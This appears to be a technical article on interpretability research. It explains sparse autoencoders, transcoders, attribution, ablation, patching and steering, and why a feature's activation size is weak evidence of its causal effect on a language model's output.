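# Sparse feature activations as evidence of causal relevance in circuit analysis

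## Sparse features, their activations and what counts as a cause

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of the work since 2023 relies on sparse features, which are directions in the network's internal state that a second network has learned to pick out. Each feature has an activation, a number that measures how strongly its direction is present at one point in a text. Researchers assemble features into circuits, which are proposed mechanisms for particular behaviours, such as choosing "is" or "are" after a noun. A large model can have a few hundred features active at every word, so researchers tend to look first at the ones with the largest activations. This assumes that a strongly active feature also has a large effect on the model's behaviour.

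### The residual stream and the trouble with neurons

A transformer, the standard type of language model, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that every layer reads from a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, through a linear map and adds its result back to the same vector. At any depth, the residual stream is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Its value at one position and one depth is a hidden state. From the last hidden state, the model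 computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no particular meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Neurons, the single units inside an MLP, look more promising because each has its own nonlinearity, so rotating their space would generally change the model's behavior. Most neurons are still hard to describe, however. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

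The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more concepts than it has dimensions, though with some interference. When one concept is present, others appear to be slightly present too. If each concept is rare, interference is also rare, and the benefit of storing more concepts outweighs it. The toy network in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) had to represent 32 input features, each absent 95% of the time, in 8 dimensions. Training dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22 well. It is less clear how far such results apply to large language models, but they give a reason to look for directions that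 do not line up with neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. Researchers record a great many hidden states from a finished model and train a separate network to rebuild each one from a few entries in a long list of directions, the dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as an exact sum. In slightly adapted notation, a hidden state x is

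$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here d_i is the decoder direction of feature i, f_i(x) is its activation, b is a constant vector and ε(x) is the error term, whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild. The activations come from the encoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each feature has a row in W_enc. The dot product of that row with x, plus a bias, is the feature's pre-activation. The function σ then sets most pre-activations to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero activation by its feature's direction and adds up the results. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

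Three choices of σ are common. ReLU keeps every positive score and zeroes the rest. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold θ, zeroes any score below it and leaves larger scores unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) brought JumpReLU to SAEs. TopK keeps the k largest scores at each token, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) adopted it. If four features have scores of 6, 1.2, 0.4 and −2, ReLU returns 6, 1.2, 0.4 and 0. JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 returns 6, 1.2, 0 and 0, and TopK with k = 1 returns 6, 0, 0 and 0.

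The choice of activation function affects what an activation means. ReLU dictionaries need a penalty on the size of activations (the L1 penalty) to keep them sparse. As Gao and colleagues point out, this penalty pushes every positive activation towards zero, so the values come out too small. JumpReLU and TopK largely separate deciding whether a feature is on from estimating how strongly it is present. With TopK, the feature with a score of 1.2 is off only because a stronger one is present, so removing the stronger one would turn it on even though its own score had not changed.

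An activation of 5 in one dictionary is not comparable with an activation of 5 in another, because the scale depends on each dictionary's conventions. In a ReLU dictionary, halving a feature's encoder weights and bias and doubling the length of its decoder direction halves the activation but leaves the reconstructed hidden state unchanged. To remove this ambiguity, researchers either fix every decoder direction at length one or, like Templeton and colleagues, define the activation as the raw value multiplied by the direction's length. Research groups also rescale the hidden states in different ways before training.

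The training objective matters most for the question of causes. The classic loss adds the squared reconstruction error to a sparsity penalty, and the language model's output appears in neither term. Bricken and colleagues point this out and count it as an advantage, because a feature's downstream effects can then serve as an independent check. By construction, f_i(x) is therefore the amount of d_i that helps to reconstruct x. A direction can account for a good part of a hidden state while later layers make little use of it. There are exceptions, such as the few dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned with an added term that penalises changes in the model's predictions.

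The error term usually gets too little scrutiny. It accounted for 1–15% of the variance of the hidden states in the small model that Marks and colleagues studied, and up to 35% in Claude 3 Sonnet. Variance is a poor measure of how much the missing part matters to the model. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's hidden states at one layer with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, the model's prediction loss rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. GPT-4 evidently uses some of what the SAE left out, which no list of feature activations includes.

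### Transcoders

An SAE describes a state. A transcoder imitates a step of computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave theirs the same encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target: given the input to an MLP, it must reproduce the MLP's output,

$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

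When a transcoder feature is active, the layer adds the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream, whereas an SAE feature's decoder direction is part of what the stream already contains.

Transcoders are useful for circuit tracing because MLPs are hard to trace through. An early SAE feature may influence a later one through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. If transcoders replace the MLPs and the attention patterns stay fixed, the direct connection between two features becomes linear, and one can calculate its strength from the weights and the earlier feature's activation. Some variants add a linear path from input to output (skip transcoders) or let one feature write to several later layers (cross-layer transcoders). In every case, the traced circuit is in the substitute, and showing that the original MLP works the same way requires separate evidence.

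SAEs and transcoders are now easy to obtain. Gemma Scope 2 provides both for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. However, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has deprioritised fundamental research on such tools.

### What a label is evidence of

The features in a trained dictionary have no labels at first. To find out what a feature represents, researchers run a large body of text through the model and look for what the passages with the feature's highest activations have in common. Templeton and colleagues illustrate each feature with examples from its top 20 passages. They named one feature after the Golden Gate Bridge because its highest activations were almost all on mentions of the bridge. With millions of features, there are too many passages for people to read, so a language model usually writes each label from a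 handful of examples.

Such a label describes what occurs alongside the feature. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, call the method "correlational rather than mechanistic". Their reason follows from the equations above, in which a feature has two sets of weights. The encoder row determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction determines what it adds when it is. Top-activating texts provide evidence about the encoder row but not about the decoder direction.

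A feature's activation measures how strongly the feature is present. It doesn't show what in the input switched the feature on, or what would change without it. Even the location of the highest activation can be misleading about which part of the input was responsible. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes a feature labelled "Despair" in an image model. On one picture, its activation peaked at a patch of background floor, but when the researchers traced which parts of the image had produced that activation, the results pointed to a heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the frame.

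The gap on the output side can be wider. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition. Turning it up makes the model write about war. Only the two facts together suggest that the feature is for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". They also tested many labels by showing a second language model three sets of generated text, one written with the labelled feature turned up and two with random features turned up, and asking it to pick the set that matched the label. For SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma 2, it picked the right set 49% of the time with labels made from top-activating texts and 56% with labels made from the tokens that the decoder direction promotes. Guessing would score 33%. Labels from activating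 texts therefore carry some information about effects, but less than labels made from promoted tokens.

Templeton and colleagues kept the two kinds of claim separate. They first tested whether the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and then whether changing the activation changes behaviour. They also remarked in passing that the largest activations have the most impact on behaviour. This is plausible for strong and weak activations of the same feature, which is the comparison they were making. But when they ranked different features on one prompt, the ranking by activation differed from the ranking by effect.

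### Ablation, patching and steering

To learn what would change without a feature, one has to change it. Templeton and colleagues used this prompt:

> John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels

Claude 3 Sonnet tends to continue with "sad". The logit difference, the score for "sad" minus the score for "happy", is a convenient measure of that tendency. One of the active features activates most strongly on texts about sadness.

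*Ablation* means setting that feature's activation to zero at one or all token positions, running the rest of the model, and measuring the logit difference again. For example, if the logit difference falls from 3 to 1, the feature was contributing 2. Liu and Deng write the operation as do(f_i = 0) and note that it amounts to subtracting f_i(x)·d_i from the hidden state while leaving everything else, including the error term, in place. Mean ablation instead replaces the activation with the feature's average over some dataset, so it removes only the difference between the feature's value on this prompt and that average.

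*Activation patching* takes the replacement value from a run on another input. For example, one might run the model on the same sentence with the quotation changed to "I want to see all my friends", record the sadness feature's activation, and insert that value into the original run.

*Steering* forces the activation to a chosen value, often far outside its normal range and often on prompts where the feature was not active. An example is clamping the sadness feature high on a cheerful prompt. In the best-known case, Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, and Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. These experiments show how a direction can change the output, but not whether the feature affected the output on prompts where it was naturally active, which is what ablation measures.

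A circuit is a claim about many features at once: that a certain subset of the model's components, with the connections between them, carries out a behaviour. Marks and colleagues test such a claim by mean-ablating everything outside the subset and computing its faithfulness,

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where m is the measure of behaviour, C the circuit, M the whole model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the full model. Running a separate ablation for each of thousands of candidate features is slow, so in practice researchers shortlist them with attribution, a quick estimate that multiplies a feature's activation by the output's sensitivity to it.

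### Causal relevance to what?

With these tools one can define the causal relevance of a feature as the difference it makes to a stated output, under a stated intervention, on a stated set of inputs. For an output measure m, a replacement value v and a set of inputs D,

$$R_i = \text{average over } x \in D \text{ of } \big[\, m(x \mid do(f_i = v)) - m(x) \,\big]$$

The quantity is undefined unless all three are specified, and changing any one of them can turn a large effect into none.

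A feature's measured effect depends on the intervention, which is the easiest factor to overlook. Marks and colleagues study the choice between "is" and "are" with pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Suppose a feature represents school occupations and has the same activation on both inputs. Patching it from one input to the other has zero effect, but setting it to zero could still badly disrupt the prediction. Both results are valid, because patching between such a pair isolates grammatical number, while zeroing measures the effect of removing everything the feature contributes.

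A feature's effect also depends on the output being measured. Ablating a feature for California had one of the largest effects when Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played, measured by comparing "Sacramento" with "Albany". Ablating it had little effect when the question was about his team's biggest rival. The choice of comparison token matters even on a single prompt. With some choices, Templeton and colleagues found that the top features related to trivia questions in general.

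Averaging a feature's effect over many prompts can hide effects in opposite directions. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same active feature in many contexts and compared how the model's logits changed. Few features changed the logits in one consistent direction. Features tied to fixed facts had more orderly effects, though these usually spread over several directions, while features tied to context-dependent operations mostly had diffuse effects.

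The formula also depends implicitly on the dictionary, because the index i refers to a feature in a particular dictionary, and different training recipes yield different dictionaries for the same model. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the simplest case they could find, features that respond to a single vocabulary item and so have a clear expected effect. Ablating one lowered the model's logit for its token in 178 of 208 combinations of model, dictionary and layer, which supports the view that such features matter. But the damage lasted under some SAE families and not others. With the LlamaScope family, the token recovered to within twice its original rank 96–98% of the time. Differences in the activation function did not explain the contrast, which left the rest of the training recipe as the most likely explanation.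 Cho, Wu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of SAE family as an experimental variable.

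## What the size and sign of an activation imply mathematically

Researchers shortlist features using attribution, a quick estimate of effect that multiplies a feature's activation by a gradient. The gradient depends on everything the model computes after the feature's layer, so a large activation can go with a large effect, a tiny effect or an effect in the unwanted direction.

### The first-order effect of removing a feature

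Let m(x) be an output of interest, such as a logit difference, treated as a function of the hidden state x at one layer and one token position. The gradient g = ∇m(x) is a vector that gives the rate at which m rises as each coordinate of x rises. For a small movement δ,

$$m(x + \delta) - m(x) \approx \delta \cdot g$$

Setting feature i to zero subtracts f_i·d_i from the hidden state, so δ = −f_i·d_i and

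$$m(x - f_i d_i) - m(x) \approx -f_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$$

The product f_i(d_i·g), without the minus sign, estimates what the feature currently contributes to the output. The gradient term, d_i·g, is the rate at which the output changes with the feature's activation. One backward pass yields g, which gives the gradient term for every feature in the dictionary.

A feature that is active at several token positions has one such product at each position, and its total contribution is their sum. The gradient differs between positions. After the last layer, only the final position is used to predict the next token, so the gradient at every earlier position is zero. A feature's activation at those earlier positions has no effect on that prediction, however large it is.

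*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an estimate for any change to the hidden state. Zero ablation moves the hidden state by −f_i·d_i, mean ablation by (f̄_i − f_i)·d_i, where f̄_i is the average activation, and steering by a fixed multiple of d_i. All three changes lie along the same line, so their estimates share a gradient term but differ in the size and sign of the change.

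The estimate is exact only if m is linear between the two states. Suppose a later part of the model computes max(0, f − 5) and the feature's activation is 8. The output is 3 and the gradient term is 1, so the estimated contribution is 8, but removing the feature lowers the output by only 3. If the later part computes min(f, 3) instead, the output is again 3 and the gradient term is 0, so the estimated contribution is 0, although removing the feature still lowers the output by 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists attention patterns, nonlinear gates and normalisation as places where this can happen in a transformer, and recommends treating large attributions as a shortlist to check by patching or ablation. Some circuit methods use integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two states.

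In practice, the estimate gets the direction of an effect right most of the time. Guo and colleagues tested it on four model-SAE pairs from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear regression of the output on the feature's activation. The regression did worse than chance, probably in part because it used only the final token position and so predicted no change for features that were active elsewhere.

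### Sizes compare only at a fixed decoder length

The scale ambiguity of activations does not carry over to attributions. If a feature's activations double and its decoder direction halves in length, nothing changes in the model. The gradient term halves too, since it contains the decoder direction, and the product stays the same:

$$2f_i \left(\tfrac{1}{2} d_i \cdot g\right) = f_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$$

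A list sorted by activation has no such protection. With a factor of 1,000 in place of 2, any active feature could reach the top of it. (In a TopK dictionary the rescaling has to come after the selection of the k largest scores, or it would change which features are active.)

With every decoder direction at length one, the activation is the length of the vector that the feature adds to the hidden state, and the attribution becomes

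$$f_i\,(d_i \cdot g) = f_i\, \lVert g \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

where θ_i is the angle between the feature's direction and the gradient. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the activation does set a ceiling: to first order, a feature cannot contribute more than its activation times the length of the gradient. How much of that ceiling it reaches depends on the angle, which the activation leaves open.

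### Four features on one prompt

Take four features with decoder directions of length one, at the same token position.

| Feature | Activation | Gradient term | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| B | 4 | −0.25 | −1.0 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| D | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Ranking the features by activation gives A, B, C, D, while ranking them by absolute contribution gives C, B, A, D, which reverses the order of the three active features. A has eight times the activation of C but a fifth of its effect. If the gradient has length 2, A could in principle contribute 24, but it contributes only 1% of that because its direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. B lowers the output, which can't be inferred from its activation of 4. D contributes nothing at present, but raising its activation to 2 would add 1.8, more than any of the active features contributes.

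The numbers are invented, and other numbers could make the two orders agree. How closely they agree depends on how widely each factor varies across the active features. Suppose the activation and the absolute gradient term vary independently on a logarithmic scale. If both have the same standard deviation on that scale, the correlation between log activation and log absolute effect is about 0.71. If the gradient term's standard deviation is three times as large, the correlation drops to about 0.32. Sorting by activation is therefore a decent shortcut when gradient terms are similar in size, but a poor one when they range from near zero to large.

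There is some evidence that direction matters a great deal. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that pushed the internal vectors of language models in random directions and measured the change in prediction loss. The length of the push predicted the change only weakly, and the effect varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the direction. The first-order estimate predicted the change better, especially in later layers and for smaller pushes. Random directions are not SAE features, but in GPT-2, from layer 3 onwards, the loss was more sensitive along the difference between two real hidden states than along random directions. If features make up those differences, their gradient terms should tend to be larger than those of random directions, which is some reason to look at active features first.

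Olmo and colleagues also see a problem with which features the dictionary learns in the first place. Training an SAE to minimise reconstruction error does little to make it learn a direction with small activations, even if the model relies heavily on that direction. They changed the TopK rule to select active features by the activation plus a heavily weighted product of the activation and the absolute gradient term. With the same number of active features, the resulting reconstructions damaged GPT-2's predictions slightly less than those of an ordinary TopK SAE. Weighting the gradient too heavily made both the reconstruction and the predictions worse.

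Guo and colleagues give a real case that resembles A and B. Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The researchers ranked features by how strongly their activations were statistically associated with the model's answers. Removing the top-ranked feature moved the hidden state four times as far as removing the 23rd-ranked feature did, but it barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. They picked this prompt afterwards as an illustration, so it shows that such gaps occur but not how common they are.

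A feature can change a model's predictions even when it has little direct effect on any one logit. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Near the end of Gemma 2 2B, some of these point mostly into a part of the residual stream that accounts for much of the stream's length but has almost no effect on the final conversion to logits. Removing one pair of them lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, making the model more certain. This probably happens through normalisation, because the model divides its hidden state by a measure of its length before converting it to logits, so a long component with almost no direct effect on the logits shrinks all the others. When Sun and colleagues froze that scaling factor, the effect on entropy became much smaller. Other features of the same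 kind had a negligible effect on entropy.

### Averages over many prompts

Researchers often describe a feature by its average activation on a task. The average contribution is not the average activation times the average gradient term, because the two can rise and fall together:

$$\mathbb{E}[f_i\,(d_i \cdot g)] = \mathbb{E}[f_i]\;\mathbb{E}[d_i \cdot g] + \text{cov}(f_i,\; d_i \cdot g)$$

For example, suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one prompt in ten and zero on the rest, and its gradient term is 0.5 where it is active and −0.05 elsewhere. The average activation is 1 and the average gradient term is 0.005, so their product is 0.005. The true average contribution is 0.5, a hundred times as much. Guo and colleagues single out rarely active features as where this covariance arises.

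They also prove the stronger result that, without gradients, hidden states and outputs recorded on a set of prompts cannot determine the effect of pushing along a direction in which the recorded states never differ. The proof adds a slope along such a direction to the model's true output function, chosen so that the added term is zero on every recorded state. The new function gives the same recorded outputs, so no correlation, regression or other statistic computed from the records can distinguish it from the original. But under the new function, the effect of pushing along that direction can be any number, positive or negative.

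The theorem matters less when the prompts cover more directions, as a very large and varied set would. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, each group held at most eleven prompts, which can differ along at most ten directions in a space of hundreds or thousands. This helps explain why nearly all of a typical steering movement lay outside the recorded range. Circuit studies often use small sets of prompts built from one template, and the theorem applies fully to these. A researcher who has the model's weights can avoid the problem by computing the gradient.

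### Where the sign of an effect comes from

Activations in standard dictionaries are never negative. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) traces this to the fact that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each correspond to one step of a classical sparse coding algorithm that requires coefficients to be non-negative. The sparsity constraint is a penalty on the sum of the activations for ReLU, a penalty on the number of active features for JumpReLU, and a hard cap on that number for TopK.

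Because f_i is never negative, the sign of a feature's contribution comes from the gradient term. The gradient depends on the feature's decoder direction and the later weights. It also depends on the prompt, because attention patterns and gates change from one prompt to the next. A positive activation therefore does not show whether the feature promotes or suppresses an output. Sun and colleagues found features late in Gemma 2 2B that affect large sets of tokens starting with the same letter. Some boost the tokens and others suppress them, but the activations are positive in both cases. In the "Turkish" example, the 23rd-ranked feature was active and suppressed the correct answer.

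The sign also depends on the order of subtraction, which differs between papers. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a feature's influence as the output with the feature minus the output without it, so feature B scores −1.0. Guo and colleagues score the change that the intervention causes, so zero-ablating B scores +1.0. The causal relevance R_i also follows the second convention, since it subtracts the original output from the altered one. Both conventions are valid, but a reader who confuses them will mistake a suppressing feature for a promoting one.

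The choice of output can flip the sign again. This happens when the two tokens in a logit difference are swapped, or when the output is loss, which rises as the prediction gets worse. Olmo and colleagues take the absolute value of the gradient term, which avoids this problem but discards the direction of the effect. Shu and colleagues in practice keep only features with a positive influence, so their analysis would exclude a feature like B however strongly it suppressed the answer. They also average each feature's influence over all token positions, so a feature that helps at one position and hurts at another could have an average near zero.

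### Opposite pairs and negative activations

Some quantities in a model vary in both directions around a midpoint. A dictionary that allows only non-negative activations can represent such a quantity with two features, one for each side, that have opposite decoder directions. Sun and colleagues scored every feature by how nearly opposite its encoder and decoder weights were to those of its best-matched partner, where 1 means exactly opposite. Most features that were active on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. This held in both GPT-2 and Gemma, and with both TopK and JumpReLU. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the same arrangement for a simplified one-dimensional case, in which two opposite features are optimal if the variable is usually present and one feature is optimal if it is mostly absent.

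For such a pair, the meaningful number is the difference between the two activations. If one feature is at 3 and its partner is at 0, removing the active feature has the same effect as raising its partner to 3, because both bring the hidden state to the midpoint. The two features' gradient terms are negatives of each other. Treating the features separately would give the active one a large attribution and its partner none, although they describe a single coordinate.

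The two sides of a pair may not have fixed meanings either. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found pairs in which the active side tended to switch when a text changed topic. They steered towards one side or the other and asked a language model whether the continuation was more like passages that activate one side or passages that activate the other. For the eleven pairs where steering worked best, the language model could not tell in 2–5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, compared with 53–80% when they came from other texts. The two sides may stand for whichever two ideas the current text contrasts, though Sun and colleagues admit that a general property too abstract to name is hard to rule out.

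A researcher can also force an ordinary feature below zero, as Gao and colleagues did with a feature for profanity. Setting the activation to a value v changes the output by about (v − f_i)(d_i·g). On a clean prompt the profanity feature is already at zero, so ablating it does nothing, but setting it to −3, a value the encoder can never produce, moves the hidden state away from the profanity direction. The experiment shows how reversing the direction affects the model, and the reverse may or may not represent the opposite of profanity. It doesn't measure what the feature was contributing.

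Other dictionaries allow negative activations. AbsTopK, proposed by Zhu and colleagues, keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. Given scores of 6, 1.2, 0.4 and −2, TopK with k = 2 returns 6, 1.2, 0 and 0, whereas AbsTopK returns 6, 0, 0 and −2. One AbsTopK feature was positive on "man" and negative on "woman". When activations can be negative, the sign of an effect depends on both the activation and the gradient term, so a negative activation with a negative gradient term promotes the output. Negative activations also bring back a version of the scale problem, because multiplying a feature's activations and its decoder direction by −1 changes nothing in the model. Which side of a feature counts as positive is therefore an arbitrary result of training.

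Zhu and colleagues report that AbsTopK has lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU at most sparsity levels and steers somewhat better. When they steered Qwen3-4B to resist harmful requests, its score on the HarmBench safety test rose from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK and to 78.2 with TopK. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and to 75.2 with TopK.

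In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) did not find the improvement in reconstruction. AbsTopK's error was higher than TopK's on the language model Pythia-160M (0.177 against 0.166) and on the image model DINOv2. They suggest differences in training procedure as a reason. AbsTopK did improve stability. When they trained two dictionaries on the same Pythia data and matched their features, the sets of active features overlapped by 63%, compared with 40% for TopK.

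Signed dictionaries also make ablation harder to interpret. Zero means that a feature is absent in a non-negative dictionary, but it is the midpoint of an axis in a signed one, so moving a feature from −2 to zero is not the same as removing a concept. Nelson and colleagues suspect that this explains why AbsTopK did worse than TopK (0.330 against 0.381) on a benchmark that zeroes features to rid a classifier of a misleading cue. Zhu and colleagues had reported clear gains from AbsTopK on that type of test, so the question remains open.

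*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman et al., 2026) replaced AbsTopK's fixed count of active features with learned thresholds on both sides of zero, then tested whether the sign has causal meaning. For each of 146 features, the test set the activation to a large positive value and a large negative value and compared the changes in next-token log-probabilities across the vocabulary. A score of 1 means the two changes are mirror images. The average was 0.83, and AbsTopK features did about as well. Pushes of the same length along random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because pushing either way disrupted the model similarly. The first-order term, which reverses with the direction of the push, evidently dominated for the signed features but not for the random directions.

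Pairs of nearly opposite features from a non-negative dictionary scored between −0.38 and −0.71, no better than random directions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each pair represents a single axis. But Wieciech and colleagues chose their 30 pairs by matching decoder directions across a dictionary, whereas Sun and colleagues found the closest opposites among very frequently active features. The two results may therefore concern different kinds of pair.

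Causal opposition rarely corresponded to opposite concepts. In a blind comparison of the texts that drove each feature positive with those that drove it negative, two language models agreed on a nameable opposition for 2 of 135 features (1.5%). The two sides seemed unrelated for 64% of features, about the same as for sides paired at random. The training objective is enough to explain this, because it rewards combining two features that point in opposite directions and rarely occur together, whether or not a person would call them opposites. The practical benefit is greater capacity, as a signed dictionary half the width of an ordinary one matched or nearly matched its reconstruction and had far fewer features that never activated. At full width, however, training collapsed on one model's residual stream until Wieciech and colleagues changed how they reset the thresholds of unused features.

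### Compared with what baseline?

Two correct attributions of the same feature can differ because the researcher chooses v in the general form (v − f_i)(d_i·g), while the prompt determines the gradient term. The four features in the table below average 11, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 on similar prompts, and have values of 12, 4, 0 and 2 on one contrasting input.

| Feature | Change if set to zero | Change if set to its average | Change if set to the other input's value |
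|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.24 | −0.02 | 0 |
| B | +1.0 | +0.75 | 0 |
| C | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| D | 0 | +0.45 | +1.8 |

B is the second most important feature when the baseline is zero, but it has no effect when the baseline is the contrasting input, because it is equally active on both inputs. The same change of baseline moves D from last place to first. A's activation is close to its average, so mean ablation barely changes it.

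The effect of mean ablation also depends on which text the average is taken over. A feature with an activation of 8 on one token in a thousand, and zero elsewhere, averages 0.008 over general text, so mean ablation is nearly the same as zero ablation. Over prompts from the same template, the average may be close to 8, and mean ablation then barely changes the activation.

What a zero activation means also depends on the dictionary. When every feature is zero, the hidden state reduces to the constant vector b plus the error term, and b depends on how the dictionary was trained. The standard TopK recipe starts b at a kind of median of the training data. A feature is therefore absent relative to a typical hidden state, as learned by that dictionary. Olmo and colleagues use a baseline of zero and contrast it with the original form of attribution patching, which takes the baseline from a second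 prompt.

A feature can help explain the model's behavior even when it is inactive. When f_i = 0, its attribution with a baseline of zero is also zero, and this first-order estimate is exact because setting the feature to zero changes nothing. After "The teacher", a feature for plural nouns would be at zero, and that could be a large part of why the model continues with "is". Patching in the feature's value from "The teachers" would reveal this effect, but ablating each active feature in turn would not.

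The gradient term can be computed even for inactive features as d_i·g, where g is the gradient with respect to the hidden state. Differentiating through the encoder would give zero, because ReLU and JumpReLU are flat where a feature is off. Ranking the whole dictionary by gradient term alone is not much help, because many of the millions of inactive features will have large gradient terms but no realistic prospect of being active on prompts like the current one. Feature D deserves attention because a comparable input raises its activation to 2.

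A feature's direction can be present in the hidden state even when its activation is zero. For example, a JumpReLU feature with a score of 0.9 and a threshold of 1 has an activation of zero, and the component of the hidden state along its direction ends up in the error term or in the activations of similar features. The model's later layers receive the full hidden state, so they can still use that component.

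## Experiments with concepts known in advance

No one has a complete list of the concepts that a large language model uses, so researchers cannot check a dictionary against one. Instead, they can plant concepts in artificial data or choose a task with a few obvious variables, such as the first letter of a word. They can then test whether a feature fires (has a nonzero activation) whenever its concept is present, and whether changing the feature has the effect that its label suggests.

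### Thirty-two concepts in eight dimensions

Mohamed Abdessalem Bal, an independent researcher, ran such a test in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026), using the toy network that compresses 32 concepts into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the network's hidden states. For each of the 22 concepts, Bal picked the feature whose decoder direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to the concept's direction. A concept counted as recovered if that similarity was at least 0.90. This common way of scoring dictionaries ignores the encoder.

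Bal then tested each matched feature by ablation and by steering. For ablation, Bal took inputs that contain only one concept, set the matched feature to zero and ran the result through the network's output stage. The ablation's specificity is the drop in that concept's output divided by the average change in all the other outputs. A value near 1 means the ablation affected the target output about as much as the other outputs, on average. For steering, Bal started with inputs that lack the concept, forced the feature on and measured the rise in the concept's output relative to the other outputs in the same way.

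Bal compared a good TopK SAE, which kept 4 features active and recovered all 22 concepts, with a degraded one, which kept 13 active. That was far too many for data that average 1.6 concepts at once. In the first run, the median ablation specificity was 169 for the good SAE and exactly zero for the degraded one. The degraded SAE's median was zero because in 17 of its 22 feature-concept pairs, the matched feature never fired in 500 samples of its concept, so there was nothing to ablate.

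The abstract claims from this result that "up to 77% of features passing a standard recovery bar" are causally inert, but the body does not support that claim. Seventeen of 22 is 77%, but the 22 are all the matched pairs, including poor matches. Degraded SAEs of this type recovered only about 11% of the concepts, or two to three of the 22. The body identifies only one of the 17 silent features as clearing the bar, with a cosine of 0.92.

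Bal later retrained both SAEs with a fully deterministic procedure and counted only recovered concepts. In the good SAE, 2 of 22 matched features never fired, compared with 3 of 18 in the degraded one. With the same settings, the degraded SAE had previously recovered only two or three concepts. Bal attributes the change to the new procedure converging on different weights and considers it an accidental robustness check that the overall pattern survived. Because the number of recovered concepts can change this much between runs, a single training run is weak evidence of how common the failure is.

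Among the features that fired, those with a closer match in direction still tended to have more specific effects when ablated. The correlation between cosine and the logarithm of ablation specificity was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the degraded one.

### Two concepts on one axis

The good SAE's two silent features were almost perfect matches, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. Both result from antipodal pairs, in which the network stores two concepts in opposite directions along a single axis. This arrangement causes little error if the concepts rarely occur together. When one is present, the other gets a negative reading, which the ReLU in the network's output stage discards.

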